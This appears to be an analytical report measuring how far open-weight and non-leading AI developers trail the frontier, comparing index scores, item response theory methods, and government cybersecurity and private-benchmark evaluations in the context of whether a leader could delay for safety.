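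When Artificial Analysis revised its index in September, adding harder tests, Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 53, followed by Meta at 48. Meta had ranked only eighth in Epoch AI's scores at the start of that month, though it had since released a newer model. Rankings can differ even more on specialised work. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax preparation, Anthropic's best model met a strict standard in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 6% for Meta's best, 5% for xAI's, 4.8% for OpenAI's and 3.2% for Google's.

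The timing of releases also affects the count. At the start of September, Google was more than 5 points behind on the ECI, and its best-scoring model came from its line of smaller, cheaper models. Eight weeks later, its new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index. A strict cutoff in September would have excluded a developer that was about to lead on another index.

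### Counting in months instead of points

A fixed number of points represents less time when progress speeds up. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so 4 points represented eight months of progress. At the rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, 4 points represent about three and a half months. Time is a more useful measure than points for the selection argument.

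The next table shows how many developers had released a model that scored at least as high as the frontier three, six or twelve months earlier. All counts use Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026.

| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2024 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| End of 2024 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| End of 2025 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 September 2026 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

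At the end of 2023, OpenAI was the only developer in the first two columns, since nobody else had matched GPT-4 nine months after its release. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were nearly level, with Mistral and Google close behind. Then OpenAI's first reasoning models left everyone else more than three months behind. Since then, few developers have been within three months of the frontier, though quite a few have been within twelve.

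These lags are backward-looking, so applying them to a pause requires assuming that followers improve as fast as the frontier did. On that assumption, a leader that paused in September 2026 would have had one rival able to overtake it within three months, four within six and nine within a year. The many-developers premise is then false for a safety method that takes a few weeks and largely true for one that takes a year. The answer is less certain for delays of about six months, because xAI missed that cutoff by 0.07 points. At the end of 2025, Anthropic missed the three-month cutoff by even less.

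### Who has held first place

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI since March 2023. In eight of the 17 changes of lead after GPT-4, one OpenAI model replaced another, so the lead passed between companies only nine times. OpenAI held the lead for about 80% of the period up to September 2026, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

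This is the narrowest of the counts, and it exaggerates small differences. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it was 0.6 points short of first place, so xAI may have led for a few weeks. A developer can also be a serious competitor without ever leading. Even if Google had never been ahead, being a few months behind would still have limited how long OpenAI could wait.

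The record is better evidence about whether new companies can take the lead. In three and a half years, no company founded after GPT-4's release has led the index. Artificial Analysis found that one or two developers at a time held the frontier on its own index for most of the period since late 2022.

### How quickly a given level spreads

OpenAI had the only model at GPT-4's level for 50 weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Google followed in May, Meta and Mistral in July, and Alibaba in September. Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek joined them in December, bringing the total to nine organisations. By September 2026 there were 14.

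In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena at the end of 2024. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's preferences, using votes between two anonymous answers. It covered companies that Epoch AI had not scored, such as Cohere and Reka AI. Amazon ranked above GPT-4 in Willison's count but below it on the ECI. GPT-4's ECI score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from 121 to 130, and only six organisations had a model above that whole range at the end of 2024. The number of organisations with GPT-4-level models at that time was therefore somewhere between six and 18, depending on the test and on how far above GPT-4 a model had to score.

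Later levels spread faster. The table counts the organisations that had reached each level, including the first.

| Level | First reached | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 | 10 |

This is the best evidence in these scores for the many-developers premise. If a level of capability is dangerous in itself, for example because it lets people build weapons, then within a year about ten organisations will be able to provide it, whatever the first one does. One of the ten, the American start-up Thinking Machines, scores only 0.2 points above GPT-5, but leaving it out changes little.

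The faster spread of capabilities matters less in a competition to have the best system, because the frontier has also moved faster. The best model was 0.3 points better than GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release, and 12 points better than GPT-5 a year after GPT-5's. A company that matched GPT-4 in early 2024 was at the frontier, but one that matched GPT-5 in the summer of 2026 was nearly a year behind the frontier.

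### Entrants and dropouts

Few of the developers that were close to the frontier in 2023 and 2024 have stayed there. Mistral, a French company, was 2.5 points behind in July 2024. Its Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, was 19 points behind and scored slightly below o1, which was then 16 months old. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, was within 10 points of GPT-4 in late 2023, but none of its models since March 2024 has a score. Amazon's Nova Pro, released in December 2024, scored below GPT-4. Epoch AI's September table has no newer Amazon model, so it doesn't show where the company stands now.

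Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 was one point behind the best model in July 2024. Llama 4 was more than 11 points behind in April 2025, and Meta had no other scored model for a year. It returned in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model about 6 points behind. A large company with enough money can evidently return after a year's absence, so a count at any one date may leave out developers that matter later.

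xAI has moved up and down more than once. It was 12 points behind at the end of 2024, almost level in July 2025, 9 points behind with a trial version of Grok 4.3 in April 2026, and 6 behind in August. DeepSeek's record is similar. In January 2025 its R1 was only 3 points behind o1, but V4 Pro was over 12 points behind when DeepSeek released it in April 2026. The August version recovered about 5 of those points.

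Moonshot is the clearest case of a newcomer that kept up. Its first scored model, Kimi K2, came out in July 2025 and was 7 points behind the frontier. Over the following year the frontier rose 15 points, and Kimi K3 was 5 points behind.

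## The open-weight lag on public benchmark indices

An open-weight model near the frontier matters more to the many-developers premise than another closed model does. It gives many organisations a starting point they could not have built themselves, and any of them can remove a safety method the original developer used.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models two to seven months behind the best closed ones. Much of the variation comes from researchers combining different tests and using different rules to decide when an open-weight model has caught up.

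### Turning many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark cannot track the lag for long, because the best models soon score close to 100% on it. Item response theory avoids this problem. It comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, the theory gives a test-taker of ability θ a chance of σ(θ − δ) of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower.

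The ECI applies this to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should score σ(α(*C* − *D*)) on a benchmark with difficulty *D*. The slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

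The method can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the easy one, which puts its capability 10 points above A's. B also scores 50% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 10 points more difficult than the easy one. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its capability is 10 points above B's and 20 above A's.

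Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or training compute. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results lie between 10% and 90%, since results near either end contain little information.

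Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. They acknowledged that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A follower that concentrates on the same skills as the leader can therefore look closer or further away depending on which benchmarks the index includes.

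### From a score to a lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis also estimates with item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. The lag at release was 64 days, the time since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach that level. No better open-weight model appeared over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days.

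By then Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the frontier to 368, but this 31-point difference does not affect the calculated lag of 93 days.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops. If a model has a lag of *L* days at release and remains the best open-weight model for *T* days, the average lag over that period is *L* + *T*/2. A model that starts 64 days behind and leads for 90 days has an average lag of 109 days. Lags at release are therefore the low points of the series and are not comparable with averages over time.

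Raschka's other lags at release are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024), 130 for DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 95 for Kimi K3 (July 2026) and 175 for Amazon's Ergo (December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was half of R1's but about the same as Llama 3.1 405B's, so whether the lag is shrinking depends on the starting point. Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

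Small differences in score can also produce large differences in lag. Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 323 instead of 337, or 4% less, its lag at release would have been 148 days instead of 64. This is because closed models raise the frontier in steps, and the lag of a follower that just misses one step is measured from the date of the previous step.

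### Epoch AI's averages

Three studies by Epoch AI give four averages based on the ECI, each with its own rule for when a follower counts as having caught up.

| Comparison | Period | Rule for catching up | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | Score not significantly lower | 3.5 months |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of resampled data | 4 months |
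| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | Higher central estimate | 6 months |
| Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | Within 1 ECI point | 7 months |

For the October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI measured the time between the first model to reach each capability level and the first open-weight model to do so. The 90% confidence interval for the average lag runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. At times there was no gap, as in summer 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model.

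For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI instead calculated a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May and took the average. To allow for uncertainty, it repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the index. An open-weight model counted as level with an earlier closed model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these samples. The noisier the scores, the more easily a weaker model meets this lenient threshold, which shortens the measured lag. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, which is close to Raschka's rule, lengthens the average lag from four months to six.

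Six months seems the better central figure for early 2026. The average gap in capability was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. The change in Epoch AI's estimate from three months to four doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind, because Epoch AI changed its method and four months is well within October's interval.

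The comparison between countries gives the longest average lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months. The gap was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap largely overlaps with the gap between open and closed models. But Llama 3.1 405B was American and open-weight, so it reduced only the open-weight lag. The two comparisons also use different rules for ties.

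Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded instead that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". On the ECI, the gap had never been shorter than four months.

### A gap that closes and reopens

An average also doesn't show how the lag changes over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue that the gap moves in cycles. A leading developer finds a new method and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did and copy it, which closes the gap until the next new method reopens it.

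They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, when developers mainly made models larger; reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024; and agentic, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools. They use different tests for each era because old tests cannot distinguish between new models. They scale each result against the era's best, then average the scaled results. Llama 2 70B was 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo at the start of the first era, while DeepSeek-R1 was only 12.1 points behind o1 at the start of the second.

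Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open-weight models need to match the first leading closed model has roughly halved with each era. The table adds a comparison with how often the leaders released new models. The 17 months for the first era is an assumed figure, set at twice the figure for the second.

| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time to match | Days between leaders' releases | Time to match, in releases |
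|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 | 3.6 |

Open-weight models now catch up in fewer months, but the leaders release models about four times as often as in the first era, so the lag has not shrunk when measured in the leaders' releases. This comparison is also rough, because a release may represent less progress than it used to. Still, it suggests that open-weight models have mostly kept pace with a faster field instead of gaining on it.

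The halving depends on three eras whose boundaries the analysts chose afterwards. If the last era started with GPT-5.2, the lag would have fallen by less than a third. The choice of tests also affects the measured lag. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched a closed model from 130 days earlier, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. On SemiAnalysis's tests, DeepSeek reached that level four months later, with a new version of R1.

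The idea of cycles is more convincing than the exact rate, because the ECI shows the same break. Open-weight models were level with the frontier in the summer of 2024 and clearly behind it after the first reasoning models. If this pattern continues, a leader can delay with the least risk to its lead soon after it finds a new method. A lag measured late in a cycle, when copying is nearly complete, would understate how long a lead the next discovery gives the developer that makes it.

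### The forecast that the gap would close in December 2026

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, written around June 2026, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the open-weight lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not take the date entirely seriously, but others were sharing similar charts online.

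On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The best open-weight model matched a closed model from September, and Ergo, released two days earlier, matched a closed model from June.

This is strong evidence against the forecast, though not an exact test, because Dborin and Raschka used different indices from the same firm. The Progress Index keeps one scale over time, while the Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that five of the nine tests in the December Intelligence Index were new since June, and the other four were revised versions of earlier ones. A trend line through the June version therefore doesn't give a definite prediction for the December version.

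The slope of the line also depended on how large the lag looked at the start. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) scored models of all ages on the June version of the Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and stood at 3.4 months with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But on Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, DeepSeek V3 was only about three and a half months behind at release. The June version relies on hard tests, and yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable. If the same problem exaggerated DeepSeek V3's lag, it also made the line too steep.

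Dborin had already repeated the analysis on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend over time. The lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two in coding but had grown moderately on most other tests, which suggests that the closing gap largely reflected progress in coding.

### One model, four different lags

Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of tests can affect the measured lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated the model's lag on two indices just after Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026. Each lag is a range because the model's score falls between those of two earlier American models.

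| Measure | Lag of Kimi K3 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's tests for the agentic era | None (it scored above Claude Fable 5) | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Progress Index | 3.1 months | Raschka |
| ECI, provisional score | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |

With a provisional ECI score of 155.5, Kimi K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). Epoch AI later put the model at 157.3, but it also raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by 2.4 points between May and September, so the lag may not have changed much.

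The measures differ mainly in which skills they weight most heavily. Tests of agents and coding made up 58% of the Intelligence Index in July. Moonshot's announcement had a similar emphasis, with 24 of the 35 benchmarks it published testing agents or vision and none testing long documents, biology or cybersecurity. However, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on a hard mathematics test run by Epoch AI. Lags in other areas are also longer than the general average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

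The lag that matters depends on what developers compete for. Customers who want a coding assistant could switch to an open-weight model that is a month or two behind, so a leader that accepts a delay for safety could quickly lose them. A race to automate scientific research depends on broader abilities, for which a lag of four to seven months seems more realistic. Despite the test results, SemiAnalysis's own staff preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it.

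Followers may also train their models for the tests. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers do more of this, citing their models' weaker results on private tests.

Under the ECI formula, one extra point raises a model's expected score by about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI near the middle of each benchmark's range. If targeted training added 5 percentage points to a follower's score on every test like these, its ECI would rise by roughly 1 to 2.5 points. At the frontier's recent pace, that would make the lag look about one or two months shorter than it is.

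### How long followers need to reach the present frontier

All of Raschka's figures are backward-looking, as are Epoch AI's for 2026. A leader considering a delay needs to know the forward-looking lag.

scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, and put its ECI at about 161. The trend for Chinese models as a group reaches that level in March 2027, 11 months after the model's release. Moonshot's own trend reaches it on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months. Part of that time had already passed when scaling01 wrote. From the announcement of Kimi K3 in July, the remaining wait was about five months for Moonshot and nearly eight for the group trend.

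These forecasts assume that each developer keeps its recent pace. scaling01 estimated gains of 13.8 ECI points a year for Moonshot, 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview). At those rates, Moonshot would roughly keep pace with OpenAI but fall further behind Anthropic, and its forward-looking lag behind Anthropic would be longer than its backward-looking one.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. scaling01 had put Fable 5 only a point below Mythos Preview, so Moonshot seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview about seven weeks before the date forecast from its trend. The comparison is loose because it combines two indices.

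A leader's forward-looking lag can be measured once a follower has caught up. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and an open-weight model had passed it 148 days later, just under five months. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. A leader that stopped at its public level in the first half of 2026 could therefore have expected an open-weight model to match it in about five or six months. These followers could still learn from leaders that kept advancing, so they might have needed longer if all the leaders had stopped.

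All these dates refer to public releases. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

### When frontier performance reaches home computers

Most of these open-weight models still need a data centre. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is more than 40 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card. In practice, only organisations that have expensive hardware, or customers who rent it, can use such a model.

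Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year. The finding predates the agentic models of 2026. A small model that matches an older one on benchmarks may also still know less or handle long tasks worse.

People with home computers do not become frontier developers this way, because at the recent pace the frontier rises by about 14 ECI points in the year they wait. But if a given level of capability is dangerous in itself, restraint by every company that runs a data centre would keep it out of private hands for at most about a year once an open-weight developer is willing to publish a small enough model.

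## The lag on tests that developers have not seen

Public benchmarks may make developers behind the frontier look closer to it than they are. Developers can train their models for these benchmarks, and questions that circulate online can end up in training data by accident. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the closed frontier in early 2026, and Raschka measured a lag of 93 days in December. On tests that developers have not seen, or have had little reason to train for, the lag is more often six to ten months.

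### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

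CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains, and DeepSeek could not have trained on two of them. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. In it, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other is ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI used a version that only a few outside companies may have seen.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
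|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, restricted) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Average of three maths contests | 98% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI used item response theory to combine the results into scores on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, and on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, it should succeed 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the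 true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The ratio applies to single tasks. The difference on a whole benchmark is smaller, because a benchmark also contains easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that neither solves. On the cybersecurity test, for example, GPT-5.5's overall odds of success were about five times higher.

### Whether the choice of tests decides the result

Critics could object that CAISI, a US agency, may have chosen tests that make Chinese models look bad, and the results give some support to this objection. On the six tests of science, maths and public software problems, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. Those six tests alone would support DeepSeek's claim that its model was about two months behind. The eight-month figure depends on the other three tests, where V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. CAISI also gave each domain equal weight,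 and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it alone may account for up to a fifth of the result.

CAISI responds that it committed to the whole suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on the results. That rules out picking unfavourable tests afterwards, but a suite can still happen to favour some models over others.

Two other facts support CAISI. The six tests on which V4 Pro did well barely separate strong models from weaker ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, scored between 87% and 93% on four of them and came within a point of V4 Pro on the other two. The ECI, which uses a different mix of tests, also gives a similar result. V4 Pro started more than 12 points behind the leader on that index, with a score close to GPT-5's 150.

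V4 Pro was also a poor representative of the followers, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out at about the same time and scored higher on the ECI. CAISI's use of V4 Pro probably explains part of the difference between the eight months CAISI found and Epoch AI's average of four.

### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI had already found the pattern of good results in maths and weaker ones on longer practical tasks in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93% on one maths contest, slightly above GPT-5. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. It also did worse than Claude Opus 4 on all three tests of software engineering and cybersecurity, although Opus 4 was more than five months old when Moonshot released its model.

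The next evaluation suggests a shorter lag than V4 Pro's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model, released in June 2026, at about the overall level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

The lag fell from eight months to six, but the two figures come from different sets of benchmarks. The 15 benchmarks in the July assessment do not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests. On PortBench, the only unpublished test that CAISI used both times, the newer model, GLM-5.2, scored 42% and V4 Pro scored 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

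Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, an independent test, GLM-5.2 scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6, compared with only 4 points below it on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering.

A single private test can also be misleading. Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, about the same as Opus 4.6 and 17 points below GPT-5.5. Judged on that test alone, a strong Anthropic model would seem far behind the frontier. CAISI's combined scores are better evidence than any single result, although they too depend on which tests are chosen.

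### Private and public tests compared

A comparison from around May 2026 covers eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

The comparison uses a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. It measures the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold, such as the 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1. There are about 110 such measurements.

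This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's. Suppose a new open-weight model crosses three thresholds at once, which closed models had crossed ten, seven and four months earlier. Raschka's method would give a lag of about four months, because it counts only the highest level the new model reached. Averaging the three lags gives seven months. Because the lag depends on the method, the difference between private and public tests, both measured the same way, is more informative than either figure alone.

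Some of that difference may have nothing to do with followers training for public tests:

- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private. Open-weight models may simply be weaker at reasoning.
- People who run private tests often avoid sending their questions to Chinese companies, so they use other firms' servers. Those firms sometimes run the models less well.
- Several of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, a private maths benchmark, and closed models' developers may have seen ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them to the companies' servers. This could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer.

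CAISI avoided the second problem by running GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own rented servers. It also reproduced some of the developers' public scores to check that the models were working properly. It still found a large gap on PortBench, so poor hosting cannot explain all of it.

### Cybersecurity tests

Government institutes have tested cybersecurity more thoroughly than any other skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked it since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

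AISI used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks that each measure a specific skill, with five attempts at each task. The second was long exercises in which a model must work through a simulated company network on its own. One exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of the ECI.

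| Evaluation | Follower | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, long exercise | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, combined score | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

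AISI and CAISI agree closely on GLM-5.2, even though they used different tests. AISI considers its result for the long exercises weaker evidence because it has far fewer long exercises than short tasks. V4 Pro did particularly badly on the 32-step exercise. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step exercise on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. On a separate benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the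 top US models averaged 76.2%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) notes that these US models were unnamed.

These results don't give a lag in months, because the institutes did not publish when a US model first performed as well as Kimi K3. They do show that a model can be far from the frontier on one measure and close to it on another, since Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in the same month. Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score is less certain than those of other models, because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

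Other tests of GLM-5.2 were more favourable. Security researchers found it as good as Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software bugs in some situations, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), and the security company Semgrep found that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. CAISI measured it well below both models on its two main cybersecurity tests, but CAISI tested more than finding bugs, so both findings can be correct. The nonprofit SaferAI tested cybersecurity and biology, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in each, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

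Cybersecurity tests are becoming a less reliable guide to the general lag. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software before releasing its weights (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If other developers do the same, cybersecurity tests will overstate how far behind their models are in everything else. Moonshot's change did not affect the October figure, because the weights came out in November.

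### Furniture and office work

Developers have little reason to train specifically for unusual tests, even when the tests are public. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported on a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photographs of people's progress assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. At that pace, about 5.2 points a month, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 points.

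Ordinary office work is harder to grade but closer to what customers pay for. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. The best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but open-weight models struggled even with those. These results don't give a lag in months, but they suggest that open-weight models trail by at least as much in practical work as on benchmarks. Even the top two models averaged only 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

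### Why the figures diverge

The simplest explanation is leakage of test questions or their answers into the training data. Leakage would raise scores on public tests but not on private ones, which fits the comparison of 17 benchmarks. But it cannot be the only cause, because V4 Pro was as far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, as it was on PortBench.

Narrow training on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark explains more of the lag. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student for a particular exam. DeepSeek's technical report did not include CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench or the restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, the three tests where V4 Pro did worst. That fits narrow training, though DeepSeek may also have left out tests on which it expected to do badly. Closed developers train for benchmarks too, but they have more money and business customers, so their training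 probably covers a wider range of work.

Task length also matters, because small differences in reliability accumulate. Suppose one model completes each step of a task 99.5% of the time and another 98%. If the task has 32 steps and one failure ends it, the first model finishes 85% of the time and the second 52%. This may be why AISI found a lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks and almost seven on a long exercise. However, AISI points out that a model may get stuck because it lacks the skill for one step, not because it is bad at long tasks.

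Evaluators may also get worse performance from followers' models than the developers do. Getting the best performance from a model, called elicitation, takes time and knowledge of that model. GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI did not use a prompt that Z.ai recommended. That difference is enough to change the ranking on tests where the leading models are only a few points apart. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But better prompts are unlikely to close a gap of more than 30 points on PortBench.

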